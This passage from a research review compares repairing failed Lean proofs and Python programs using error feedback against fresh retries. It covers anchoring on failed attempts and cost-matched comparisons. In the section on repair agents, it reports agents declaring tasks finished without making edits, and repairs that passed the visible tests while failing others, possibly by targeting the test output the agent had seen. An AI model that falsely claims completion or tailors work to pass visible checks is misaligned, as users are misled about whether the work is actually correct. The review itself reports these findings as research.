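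Starting over from scratch works worst on long proofs. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, and the verifier accepts a proof only if every step is right. A proof with n steps then passes with probability 0.95ⁿ, so the model needs 1/0.95ⁿ drafts on average.

| Steps in the proof | Chance that a draft passes | Average drafts needed | Steps written if the model restarts each time | Steps written if it retries each step |
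|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 1.7 | 17 | 11 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 13 | 650 | 53 |
| 100 | 0.59% | 169 | 16,900 | 105 |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 28,500 | 5.7 million | 211 |

A draft of the 200-step proof contains about 190 correct steps, and a fresh attempt discards them all. Better models reduce this problem but don't remove it. At 99% accuracy per step, the same proof would need only 7 or 8 drafts, but a proof with 1,000 steps would need about 23,000.

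### Retrying one step at a time

A defender of the second view can reply that a fresh retry does not have to cover the whole proof. The verifier can check each step as the model writes it, and the model can try again only when a step fails. The last column of the table shows the number of steps written in this case, which grows in proportion to the length of the proof. The model never reads an error message, as in the five-lemma example in the previous section.

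Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, prove that checking partial outputs greatly reduces the generation needed for a very simple task. A generator has to produce a string of D zeros, but it picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at each position. The expected number of symbols generated is D × 2ᴰ if the verifier checks only complete strings, and 2D if it checks every symbol. For 20 zeros, that is about 21 million symbols compared with 40.

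Retrying single steps can also work on a very large scale. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which disks move one at a time between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model with a 1% error rate per move would be expected to fail after about 100. The paper's system completed the puzzle without an error by asking for each move separately and drawing independent answers until one led every other by a set number of votes.

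The voting rule explains how this is possible. If the correct move has probability p and there is a single alternative, the correct move wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), where k is the required lead. With p = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the wrong move wins about once in 96 million decisions, so all the moves would be right about 99% of the time. With a lead of three, they would all be right only about 34% of the time. No formal verifier was used, but a sound one would make the task easier, because it would need only one correct answer to recognize.

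Both examples rely on conditions that a mathematical proof may not meet. Botta and colleagues assume a verifier that can determine whether a partial answer can still be completed. Lean can confirm only that a step is legal. In a proof of "A or B", the tactic `left` commits the proof to establishing A. Lean accepts this step even if A is false and only B can be proved, and every later attempt to finish the proof from there fails. A prover has to detect such dead ends and backtrack, which is why proof search keeps several branches open. Meyerson and colleagues took the division into steps as given, but in a new proof, finding the right lemmas may be the hardest part.

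A single difficult step can also account for most of the attempts. If 199 steps succeed 95% of the time and the last succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the model will need about 209 attempts for the easy steps and 1,000 for the hard one. A diagnostic that raised the success rate on the hard step to 1% would save 900 attempts, while diagnostics on all the other steps could save about ten.

Checking each step also gives the method without diagnostics more information than a verdict on the whole proof would. A report that step 37 failed is a diagnostic if the model is rewriting a complete proof, but a plain rejection gives the same information if the model is writing one step at a time. Sound checking and more attempts can therefore explain gains that come from locating an error, provided the verifier can test the parts separately. They cannot explain gains from the rest of the message, such as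 the remaining goal or the mismatched type, in the same way.

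## Does the diagnostic have to match the failed proof?

If a model uses the content of an error message, a message about some other proof should help it less. Li and Li (October 2026) tested this in Lean by swapping error messages between problems, leaving the theorem, the failed proof and the rest of the prompt unchanged. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of whether diagnostics help in formal mathematics, and also compares each kind of repair with a fresh retry.

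### One failed proof, many prompts

The experiment used Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a smaller model trained to write Lean proofs. Qwen3.6-27B ran with its thinking mode off, so it did no extended reasoning before answering.

Li and Li kept 167 MiniF2F test problems that Qwen had solved less than 25% of the time in an earlier run. Qwen had no recorded success on 132 of them. DeepSeek-Prover attempted 137 of the 167, because it had solved the other 30 on every initial attempt and so had no failed proof to repair.

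For each problem, the failed proof and its error message came from one of the model's own earlier attempts and were the same in every condition that used either. The model then made four independent attempts per condition, with no further rounds of repair, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt passed.

The main prompts all contained the theorem and the instruction "Produce a correct, complete proof." A fresh retry contained only these. The other prompts added a failure notice, followed by the failed proof, an error message, or both. Mismatched error messages came from other problems. Some were chosen at random, and others were matched to the correct error by general type and approximate length.

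| Added to the theorem and instruction | Solved by Qwen (of 167) | Solved by DeepSeek-Prover (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh retry) | 45 | 34 |
| Failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and correct error | 40 | 12 |
| Notice, failed proof and random error | 26 | 16 |
| Notice, failed proof and matched error | 27 | 12 |
| Notice and correct error | 41 | 30 |
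| Notice and random error | 39 | 32 |
| Notice and matched error | 47 | 32 |

### Recovering a loss

In repair with Qwen, the correct error raised the number of solved problems from 18 to 40, a gain of 13.2 percentage points (95% interval 7.2 to 19.2). A matched error from another problem raised it only to 27, which is 7.8 points less than the correct error (1.8 to 13.8). This difference remains statistically significant under a lenient correction for the number of comparisons in the study, but not under the stricter Holm correction.

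Yet repair with the correct error did not beat a fresh retry, which solved 45 problems. The difference was −3.0 points, with an interval from −8.4 to +2.4. Adding the failure notice to the fresh retry reduced the number solved by 12, and adding the failed proof reduced it by another 15. Adding the correct error then recovered 22 of those 27, so it was useful mainly because it offset the harm from the rest of the repair prompt.

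The two conditions are closer when compared by attempts passed than by problems solved. Of 668 attempts in each condition, 106 passed with repair and 110 with fresh retries, but repair's successes were concentrated on fewer problems.

If the correct error contained useful information about the theorem, it should also help a model that starts again without the failed proof, but there was little sign of this. In that setting, Qwen solved 41 problems with the correct error, 39 with a random one and 47 with a matched one. Li and Li then collected 16 more attempts per problem with the correct and random errors. They estimated that four attempts would solve 22.5% of problems with the correct error and 20.8% with a random one, a difference of 1.7 points (−2.1 to +5.6).

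One likely reason is that an error message refers to a particular proof, and a new proof may not contain the same mistake. On 68 problems, Lean reported an identifier it did not recognize. When the prompt included the failed proof, Qwen used that identifier again in 71% of attempts without an error message, 60% with a random one and 33% with the correct one. When the prompt left out the failed proof, the identifier appeared in 25% of attempts with the correct message and 23% with a random one. The correct message therefore helped Qwen avoid the identifier only when the prompt also included the failed proof.

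The experiment also rules out a large benefit from feedback. Across 16 feedback conditions on the two models, any advantage over fresh retries could be at most about 6 points, even after adjusting for the number of comparisons. This limit applies to a single round of repair with these models and problems.

### The effect of one instruction

The wording of the prompt affected Qwen's results as much as any diagnostic did. Qwen solved 15 problems when given only the theorem, and 45 when also instructed to produce a correct, complete proof. The median response also grew from 796 to 3,019 characters, so the instruction may have led the model to work through the problem before writing a proof.

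Repair prompts usually include such an instruction, so a fair comparison requires it in the retry prompt too. If Li and Li had compared repair with retries prompted with only the theorem, they would have found a gain of 25 problems and could have credited it to the error message.

The failure notice had no consistent effect either. Qwen solved 45 problems with the instruction alone, 46 with the notice alone, and 33 with both. With the instruction and one of five strings of random words, it solved between 42 and 49. The drop from 45 to 33 is therefore poor evidence that telling the model about a failure is harmful in itself.

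Removing the instruction also weakened the effect of the correct error. Without the instruction, adding the error to the failed proof raised the number of solved problems from 23 to 28, compared with 18 to 40 when the instruction was present. The gain was 10.2 points smaller (2.4 to 18.0), although this difference is also not significant after the Holm correction. How much a diagnostic helps seems to depend partly on what the prompt asks the model to do with it.

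### Fifty proofs in an obsolete language

Most of Qwen's recovery came from one kind of mistake. Of its 167 failed proofs, 50 used the syntax of Lean 3, an older version of the language that Lean 4 rejects. Lean 3 encloses a proof in `begin` and `end` and puts commas between steps. In one example, the failed proof started like this:

```lean
begin
  have h₂ : x = 3 * y := by linarith,
  rw [h₂] at h₁,
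```

Lean 4 does not recognize `begin`, and its error message identified the word. With that message and the failed proof, Qwen kept the same steps and rewrote them in Lean 4:

```lean
by
  have h₂ : x = 3 * y := by linarith
  rw [h₂] at h₁
```

The complete version of this proof passed. The mathematical argument had been sound, and only the syntax needed to change.

| Condition | Solved, Lean 3 failed proofs (of 50) | Solved, other failed proofs (of 117) |
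|---|---|---|
| Fresh retry | 31 | 14 |
| Failure notice | 21 | 12 |
| Notice and failed proof | 8 | 10 |
| Notice, failed proof and correct error | 25 | 15 |
| Notice, failed proof and matched error | 15 | 12 |

The correct error recovered 17 problems in the Lean 3 group, a gain of 34 points (20 to 48), and 5 in the other group, a gain of 4.3 points (−0.9 to +9.4). The failed proof also did more harm in the Lean 3 group. Showing Qwen a Lean 3 proof made it write more Lean 3, and `begin` appeared in 73.5% of its attempts on these problems, compared with 32.5% when it was given only the failure notice.

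Li and Li identified this group after the main experiment, so the split is exploratory, but it still changes how to interpret the main result. Diagnostics can help a model correct obsolete syntax, but like the formatting repairs described earlier, this is weak evidence for the first view of feedback. The prompt already asked for Lean 4 code. A standing instruction not to use `begin` and `end` might have prevented many of these failures without any feedback, but no condition included one.

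Even fresh retries solved only 14 of the other 117 problems, so a difference between prompts would be hard to detect. These results therefore don't show that diagnostics are useless for mathematical mistakes.

### A prover that ignores its errors

DeepSeek-Prover showed no benefit from the correct error. With the failed proof in the prompt, it solved 14 problems without an error message, 12 with the correct error, 16 with a random one, and 12 with a matched one. The estimated difference between correct and matched errors was zero (−3.6 to +3.6). Repair with the correct error was clearly worse than fresh retries, by 16.1 points (−22.6 to −10.2).

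Common syntax mistakes often produce identical messages, which weakens the comparison between correct and matched errors. On 37 problems, the two had the same text. Excluding these problems leaves the difference at zero but widens the interval to 5 points either way.

The version of Lean may be part of the explanation. The experiment used Lean 4.29 and a 2026 copy of Mathlib, while DeepSeek-Prover's developers had evaluated it with Lean 4.9 and a 2024 copy. Lean reported an unknown name in 18 of the model's failed proofs, and all of those names had been valid in the older library. One was `add_right_neg`, which is now called `add_neg_cancel`. The error message did not include the new name, and the model used the old one again. When the model saw both the failed proof and the correct error, it reused the outdated name in 94% of attempts on these 18 problems. A message that included the new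 name might have worked much better.

Outdated names are probably not the whole explanation. In *Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs*, a 2025 workshop paper, Gupta, Limperg and Ghai also found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B made little use of Lean's feedback, and their evaluation server ran Lean 4.9. After an error message, the model often produced incoherent text instead of valid Lean code. They suggest that it had little experience of responding to feedback because its training had consisted mainly of single attempts.

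### Sixty-four attempts

Diagnostics may need more than one round to help. Li and Li therefore ran loops of up to 64 attempts, in which each prompt included the most recent failures, as many as would fit in about 24,500 characters. Once a loop was well under way, that was typically seven failures for Qwen and 18 for DeepSeek-Prover. They ran each kind of loop ten times per problem, with 11 problems for each model. For comparison, each model also made 640 fresh attempts per problem, which Li and Li used to estimate the chance of success within 64 attempts.

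| Failures shown in later prompts | Qwen, solved within 64 attempts | DeepSeek-Prover, solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (fresh retries) | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Failed proofs | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and correct errors | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and random errors | 26.4% | 22.7% |
| Failed proofs and matched errors | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| Correct errors only | 63.6% | 67.3% |
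| Matched errors only | 57.3% | 81.8% |

These loops provide the study's best evidence that a diagnostic has to match the proof. With failed proofs in Qwen's prompt, correct errors raised success by 23.6 points over matched ones (12.7 to 35.5). Li and Li chose this as the main comparison for the matched errors before generating those runs. An exact test, suited to the small number of problems, gives p = 0.004, and the difference stays between 20 and 26 points when any one problem is left out. Mismatched errors were hardly different from no errors, so Qwen did not gain much from general information about Lean.

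Lean 3 errors made up less than 1% of the failed attempts in these loops, so obsolete syntax can't explain the result. Correct diagnostics therefore also helped Qwen with other mistakes, which the single-round experiment could not establish.

Repair with correct errors still fell behind fresh retries as the number of attempts grew. After four attempts they were almost level, at 25.5% for repair and 23.8% for fresh retries. Repair reached 36.4% after 16 attempts and 44.5% after 64, while fresh retries reached 45.6% and 62.8%. This was partly because about two thirds of Qwen's attempts in the repair loop exactly copied one of its earlier proofs.

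Repair ended 18.3 points behind fresh retries, but the interval is wide (−41.8 to +5.3) because there were only 11 problems. Repair could be much worse than fresh retries, equally good, or slightly better. For DeepSeek-Prover the gap is 50.7 points (−66.4 to −34.5), so repair was clearly worse. All four of its loops with failed proofs solved about a quarter of the runs, whichever errors they included.

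Showing the errors without the failed proofs removed most of the loss. Qwen's success rate was then 0.8 points above that of fresh retries (−13.2 to +16.4), and DeepSeek-Prover's was 8.0 points below (−26.2 to +6.5). But Qwen did about as well with histories that contained no information about the errors. It reached 58.2% when told only that each attempt had failed, and 60.0% when random words replaced the errors.

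DeepSeek-Prover did 14.5 points better with matched errors from other problems than with its own errors. The usual interval excludes zero (2.7 to 30.0), but the exact test gives p = 0.063, and only six of the 11 problems contributed to the difference. This evidence is too weak to conclude that wrong feedback helps.

Such figures vary between runs. Fresh attempts reached 67.1% in an earlier batch and 62.8% in the final one, even though both used the same prompt and random seeds. Three problems caused most of the difference. Each had at most three successes in 640 attempts, so one extra success could raise its estimated chance of success by about 10 points.

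### The same comparison at equal cost

Giving both methods 64 attempts favors repair because its prompts are much longer. On Qwen, they averaged about 9,100 tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh retry. Qwen's repair responses were shorter, though, averaging 1,640 tokens compared with 2,696. The result at equal token budgets therefore depends on which tokens are included, and Li and Li counted them in several ways.

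| Model and budget | Repair with correct errors minus fresh retries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 200,000 tokens in total | −25.9 points | −50.4 to −2.4 |
| Qwen, 20,000 output tokens | −0.4 points | −19.2 to +17.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover, 200,000 tokens in total | −73.5 points | −89.8 to −53.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover, 5,000 output tokens | −28.2 points | −43.0 to −15.2 |

Counting every token makes repair look worse than before, because Qwen can make about 71 fresh attempts with 200,000 tokens but far fewer repairs. The exact test for that comparison gives p = 0.066, though, so the result for Qwen remains uncertain. Counting only output tokens favors repair the most, and it makes repair and fresh attempts almost equal on Qwen.

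The true cost usually lies between these extremes, because model providers charge less for input than for output. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) lists the price of an output token from Claude Opus 4.7 as five times that of an input token. At that ratio, a Qwen repair would cost about 1.3 times as much as a fresh attempt, and a DeepSeek-Prover repair about five times as much. So for Qwen, comparing equal numbers of attempts is close to comparing equal costs.

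### What could have been different

The experiment covers two models, and neither reasons at length before answering. A model that does might make better use of an error message, but it might also write better fresh proofs. The problems were difficult for these two models, but not for the best provers. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports solving 93.03% of the full MiniF2F test set with 2,048 fresh attempts per problem and no self-correction.

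The choice of failed proofs affected the single-round results. The failed proofs selected from Qwen were shorter than its usual failures on the same problems, and more of them had syntax errors (51% versus 36%). This probably exaggerated the benefit of a message that identifies bad syntax. Each problem also had only one failed proof, and another might have been easier or harder to repair.

The 30 problems that Lean could not parse are a less serious flaw, and they make all the differences look smaller. Without them, Qwen's gain from the correct error rises from 13.2 to 16.1 points, and its deficit against fresh retries grows from 3.0 to 3.6 points (interval for the difference −10.2 to +2.9).

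The original checking software had also accepted 224 incomplete Qwen proofs that relied on `sorry`. Nearly all came from prompts without a failed proof, so leaving them in would have exaggerated the advantage of fresh retries. Li and Li corrected the software, then rechecked all 7,217 accepted proofs, which all passed.

For Qwen, prompts with a failed proof also included the opening lines of the Lean file, which the other prompts left out. Repair prompts therefore differed from fresh retries in two ways. Comparisons between correct and mismatched errors did not have this problem, because both prompts contained the failed proof and so the opening lines.

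The most important limitation may be how the loops presented earlier attempts. They pasted in complete failed proofs and raw error messages, without summarizing them, selecting the useful parts or searching a library. AxProverBase, the agent that did better with refinement than with repeated single attempts, kept short notes and used stronger models. Li and Li acknowledge that the two sets of results need not conflict.

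Despite these limits, there is good evidence that Qwen repairs a failed proof better with that proof's error message than with one from another problem. The effect appeared in both experiments, and in the longer loops it did not depend on Lean 3 mistakes. It did not hold for DeepSeek-Prover. There is also good evidence against using DeepSeek-Prover to repair proofs from raw histories. For Qwen, the evidence shows no advantage for repair but does not prove that repair is worse.

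It is unclear whether a diagnostic is worth keeping once the failed proof is gone. The single-round experiment makes a large benefit unlikely for Qwen. In the longer loops, however, the interval for the advantage of correct errors over matched ones runs from −6.4 to +19.1 points, so a useful effect is still possible.

### Results from other models and tasks

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply to the experiment or repeated it in Lean. Several other studies have compared repair with fresh attempts in Lean, but none swapped error messages between problems.

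Klingner and colleagues provide the closest comparison on MiniF2F. They tested 14 models on 50 problems from MiniF2F and 50 from miniCTX, a benchmark whose theorems depend on definitions and lemmas supplied with them. They compared 32 fresh attempts with up to 32 rounds of repair, in which each prompt contained only the latest proof and its error. Repair did better by an average of 7.7 points on MiniF2F, where 11 of the 14 models improved, but worse by an average of 1.4 points on miniCTX.

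The effect of repair varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 8 points from repair on MiniF2F and 22 on miniCTX, while Gemini 3 Flash gained 20 on MiniF2F and lost 24 on miniCTX. Some of this variation is chance, because the test used only 50 problems and one repair run per problem. Two Goedel models also each produced nearly identical fresh attempts, probably because their temperature setting did not take effect, and this made repair look better. Without those two models, the average gain on MiniF2F falls to 7.0 points.

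These results suggest that models stronger than the two Li and Li tested can do better with repair than with fresh retries, at least on competition problems. They don't show that the error message caused the improvement. The paper's miniCTX results contradict its conclusion that repair "consistently outperforms" independent attempts.

*SorryDB* (2026) found a larger advantage on unfinished proofs from real Lean projects, where up to 16 rounds with Lean's output solved many more proofs than 32 independent attempts. Lean's messages may be especially valuable there because a project can contain definitions the model has never seen.

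Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, used university mathematics problems and kept the total number of attempts fixed. Up to three rounds of feedback from Lean's errors improved both models they tested. The feedback worked best on local mistakes in syntax and types. Once the models had fixed those, their proofs often failed for other reasons, such as unsolved goals or a misapplied theorem. This resembles Qwen's single-round results, in which the correct error helped mainly with obsolete syntax.

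Repair can beat fresh attempts when the model is trained for it. Gupta and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of corrected errors, and it solved 50.4% of MiniF2F in eight rounds. When the prompt contained only the latest proof and Lean's response instead of the whole conversation, the same model solved 58.6%, more than their other trained versions solved with 32 fresh attempts. *Compile to Compress* (2026) also leaves out older attempts, which keeps the prompt about the same length in every round. In *OProver* (2026), which trains a prover to work with feedback, longer repair chains made better use of a fixed budget on most benchmarks. On the hardest one, PutnamBench, chains of about eight attempts worked best. Long raw histories may therefore be part of why repair did poorly in the 64-attempt loops, though not in the single-round experiment.

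Outside mathematics, *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) made a similar swap for models that write programs to control robots. Fixed advice and feedback based on other failures both worked about as well as feedback chosen for the failure at hand. Giving the advice before the first attempt led to a similar success rate and used fewer tokens per solved task. In that setting, the useful part of the feedback seems to have been general guidance about the task. But the feedback came from templates for broad types of failure, so it was much less specific than a Lean error.

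*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) is a self-described conceptual replication of earlier work on repair and resampling. It compares fresh sampling with diagnostic repair for small models writing Python, SQL and shell commands, so it does not test the Lean result. Li and Li propose more specific follow-ups, including fresh retries padded to the length of a repair prompt, error messages with only one name or line number changed, and tests of more models on larger sets of easier problems.

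## Does showing the failed attempt do harm?

In the Lean experiment, Qwen solved fewer problems when its prompt included a failed proof, and in the longer loops about two thirds of its attempts exactly copied an earlier one. This is anchoring, the tendency of a model shown its failed attempt to produce nearly the same attempt again. Outside Lean, the best evidence on anchoring comes from program repair, where a set of tests serves as the verifier. Passing tests is weaker evidence of correctness than a proof, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

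### Eight retries with and without the failed program

Verma tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models, on the 378 short Python tasks in MBPP+. Each model made one attempt at every task and up to eight retries at the tasks it failed. In one condition, the model retried without seeing its failed program. In the other three, it saw the program with only a failure notice, with the test output (the failing input, the expected value and the actual value), or with the test output and an instruction to explain the failure before rewriting.

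| Retries | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt only) | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Fresh retries | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Failed program, test output and explanation | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Showing the failed program with a notice significantly hurt the 1.5-billion-parameter model compared with fresh retries (p = 0.006), and it lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 6.9 points (p < 0.001). The methods performed similarly at 7 billion parameters, where explaining the failure had a small lead that was not significant and used 2.5 times as many output tokens as fresh retries. Adding the test output to the failed program and notice raised scores by 0 to 2.6 points, and none of these gains was significant. The test output came from the same tests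 that decided whether a program passed, so any leak of the answers would have favored the conditions that included it. Those conditions still did worse than fresh retries at the two smaller sizes.

Verma ran these models with compressed weights to fit them on a home computer, and compression might have made them worse at using a long prompt. With uncompressed weights, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still lost 6.3 points from repair with test output, almost the same as before. Models from another family, DeepSeek-Coder, also did worse when they saw the failed program with a notice, losing 13.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters and 4.5 at 6.7 billion.

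### How to measure anchoring

To measure anchoring, Verma scored how much of each program's text matched the previous program's, from 0 to 1, and counted programs scoring above 0.95 as near-copies. Between 2% and 14% of programs were near-copies with fresh retries, compared with between 33% and 68% when the prompt showed the failed program. Asking for an explanation first reduced near-copies by about a third. That condition was also the best of the three repair conditions for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, while all three tied at 1.5 billion.

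The best repair is sometimes nearly identical to the failed program, as when the only mistake is a "less than" sign pointing the wrong way. Anchoring does harm when the part that the model keeps is wrong. Verma argues that this harm should shrink as models improve, because their failed programs are closer to right. Across six combinations of model and precision, the loss from showing the failed program did shrink as the first-attempt score rose, with a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. But this trend rests on only six points, two of which are the same model at different precisions, and Verma does not treat it as a law.

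Part of that correlation arises because retries affect only the tasks that a model fails at first. The smallest DeepSeek-Coder failed 80% of all tasks at first, compared with 29% for the largest Qwen model, so the same harm per failed task would produce an overall loss almost three times as large for the weaker model. Dividing each loss by the share of tasks failed gives 14% to 18% for the four weakest combinations, 11% for the larger DeepSeek-Coder and 7% for the largest Qwen model. The correlation then falls to about 0.59. The two strongest models still lose the least per failed task, but the others show no steady trend.

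Anchoring can also be measured without having the model generate text. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) calculated how likely a model was to write a failed action before and after a record of the failure was added to its prompt. The study covered six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. All six made calls to simulated office software, such as a calendar, and three also repaired Python programs. In both settings, adding this record multiplied the odds of each token in the failed action by about 2.8.

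Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the action had worked. This separates the effect of the failed text from the effect of the message. In program repair, real error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the failed program, so the models were not simply ignoring them. But showing the failed program made repetition more likely, and this effect was typically about 61 times as large.

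The size of the increase may not carry over to ordinary repair. Gumaan created the failed programs by making one small change to correct ones, so the models would often not have written them. A model's own failed attempt starts out more likely, so its probability has less room to rise. The calculation also measures only repetition, and a retry can fail in other ways.

### Longer prompts or less variety?

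A failed attempt makes the prompt longer, and the extra length alone might confuse a model. Verma tested this by adding two solved programs from other tasks to the first prompt, which changed the scores by at most 3.5 points in either direction. But that test covered only first attempts, so it is hard to compare with a loss that built up over eight retries.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from larger models that reason at length before answering. Gu and colleagues compared independent answers with chains in which each prompt included one or more earlier answers. For the same number of answers, the independent ones did better in both competition mathematics and programming. Prompt length did not explain the gap, because Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on programming problems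 stayed between 61% and 63% when they put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of the problems. The method of choosing a final answer did not explain it either, because the gap remained when they chose the best answer from each chain in the same way as from the independent answers.

The answers in a chain were more alike than independent ones. On one similarity measure where 1 means identical in meaning, Gemini's programs averaged 0.88 when independent and 0.96 or more in chains. The models also reasoned less when the prompt contained earlier answers. With a full history, Gemini's reasoning could shrink to an average of fewer than 2,000 tokens.

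Seeing earlier answers could still make a single new answer more accurate. The disadvantage appeared when the model drew several answers and only the best one counted. Suppose a fresh answer is right half the time, so two independent ones include a right answer 75% of the time. If seeing an earlier attempt raises the success rate to 55% but makes both new answers succeed or fail together, the pair includes a right answer only 55% of the time. A verifier loop depends on varied answers. Qwen's single-round repairs in Lean fit this pattern, since almost as many repairs passed as fresh retries, but the repairs solved fewer distinct problems.

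Gu and colleagues also tested whether better feedback could make up for the lost variety. In their first programming chains, the model saw errors only from a few public tests, and the chain stopped once those passed, even if the program failed the hidden tests. When they supplied errors from all the tests, chains caught up with independent answers for two of the three models. A formal verifier is closer to this second setup, because it rejects any answer that does not meet the whole formal statement. However, using all the tests also kept the chains from stopping too early, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the content of the errors.

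### What the failed program costs and what the facts return

İşcan's first placebo study measured both how much showing the failed program hurt and how much the diagnostic helped. It used 290 cases from three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and eight earlier attempts at each case had failed. The diagnostic listed up to six failed tests with their inputs and expected outputs. Every condition allowed four new attempts.

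| Added to the original prompt | Cases solved (of 290) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh retry) | 26 |
| A notice and an instruction to write a different solution | 23 |
| Facts from failed tests | 15 |
| Notice, instruction and failed program | 8 |
| Notice, instruction, failed program and placebo text | 11 |
| Notice, instruction, failed program and facts | 26 |

Adding the failed program to the notice and instruction reduced the number of solved cases from 23 to 8. Adding the facts as well raised it to 26, level with fresh retries. When placebo text replaced the facts beside the same program, fewer cases were solved. Of the 29 cases solved under only one of these two conditions, 22 were solved with the facts (p = 0.004). The facts therefore carried useful information, but their benefit only about offset the harm done by the rest of the repair prompt.

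Both methods solved 26 cases, but only 6 were the same. Two separate runs of fresh retries would also solve partly different cases, so the small overlap doesn't show that the methods suit different tasks.

Follow-up tests weakened the evidence that the facts help. In a separate sample of 60 cases, repair with placebo text solved three that repair with facts missed, and missed one that repair with facts solved. İşcan also noticed that repair with facts had done best where the failed program already passed at least a third of the public tests, solving 10 more of those cases than fresh retries. In new attempts on 69 such cases, it solved 6 more than fresh retries (p = 0.07) and only 1 more than repair with placebo text. The original lead may have been partly luck, since İşcan had found it by searching through the results.

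### Why the two studies differ on content

Verma found no clear benefit from test output, while İşcan's first study found a large one. The placebo text cannot explain the disagreement, because showing İşcan's facts with the failed program also worked much better than showing the program alone, which is close to Verma's comparison.

The choice of tasks probably matters more. Verma counted every task in MBPP+, including the many that a model solves on its first or second attempt. İşcan counted only tasks that remained unsolved after eight attempts. Both studies used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP+, where 47 of İşcan's 365 tasks met that condition. Repair solved six of them with the facts and one without. The five extra tasks are 1.4% of the benchmark, so an effect of this size could easily go unnoticed in Verma's results.

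The prompts also differed. İşcan showed the model the failed program that had passed the most tests, while Verma showed the previous attempt. Several failed tests beside a nearly correct program may be more useful than one failed test beside a poor program. Neither study varied these details separately, so this is only a possible explanation.

İşcan's second study, *Form, Not Content?* (2026), produced a result closer to Verma's. It tested a system that learned from errors and used them to write the repair prompt. Of 40 difficult cases, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 10 when the prompt contained real error information and 12 when it contained a placebo with the same layout.

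İşcan also trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model, on 1,964 examples that paired tasks and failed programs with their errors. The adapter trained on the correct pairs solved 8 cases, as many as the model without an adapter, while one trained on shuffled pairs solved 10. These counts cover only public tests, because İşcan had planned to run the hidden tests only if the first results were positive.

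The second study did not confirm that real error information helps more than a placebo, but it did not test whether the two were equally good. With 40 cases, it could miss a moderate benefit. Its criterion for success was at least five more cases solved with real error information than with the placebo, a lead of 12.5 percentage points.

### When remembering the failure may help

Agents that repair real software may respond differently, because their record of a failure contains more than a wrong answer. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 75 bugs from Python projects. An agent could inspect files, edit them and run tests, with at most eight responses per attempt. After a failure, the researchers restored the original files and varied what the agent read about its last attempt.

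The smaller of the two models, gpt-5.4-mini, failed 181 attempts. Plain retries fixed 29.8% of these failures, and retries with a shortened transcript of the failed attempt fixed 39.2%. The difference was not significant (interval −0.5 to +18.9 points). The transcript might have helped a lot or hardly at all, but harm as large as Verma found is unlikely. The estimate for the larger model, gpt-5.4, was similar, but its interval was much wider.

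A second experiment added a condition with only a failure notice:

| Added to the original prompt | gpt-5.4-mini (156 failures) | gpt-5.4 (85 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 48% |
| Failure notice | 31% | 41% |
| Notice and transcript | 43% | 58% |
| Notice and a lesson written by the model | 37% | 47% |

The smaller model did significantly better with the transcript than with the notice, by 12 points. This was the only significant difference among the experiment's twelve planned comparisons, and this part of the experiment stopped before covering every failure. Still, the result is the opposite of İşcan's, where adding the failed program to the notice and instruction made small models do much worse.

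Much of the apparent benefit of showing the transcript came from getting the agent to change something. In the first experiment, 30.9% of plain retries ended without an edit to any Python file, compared with 13.8% of retries with the transcript. Some agents that made no edit had declared the task finished, and others had run out of responses. Among retries that edited a file that the real fix also changes, success rates were almost equal: 44% without the transcript and 46% with it. A transcript also shows what the agent learned about the project, which could save some of its eight responses. Neither benefit would arise when a model has to write one short program or proof in a single response.

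Tests are a weak check here too. Ye and colleagues ran the successful repairs through each project's full test suite. Of the 71 successful retries with the transcript, 11 failed other tests that the real fix passes, compared with 3 of the 54 successful plain retries. Excluding these repairs reduced the transcript's advantage from 9.4 points to 5.0. The agent may have aimed its changes at the test output it had seen, although many of the additional failures involved formatting or timing rather than the program's main behavior.

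### Keeping the better attempt

A loop can also include a step that selects which failed attempt to show. The system in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* begins with one Lean proof from a general-purpose model and one from a specialist prover. If both fail, a language model acting as judge picks the more promising one. In each round, a model revises that proof using Lean's errors, and the judge keeps either the revision or the earlier proof. Only Lean can accept a finished proof. If the judge rejects several revisions in a row, the system starts again with two new proofs.

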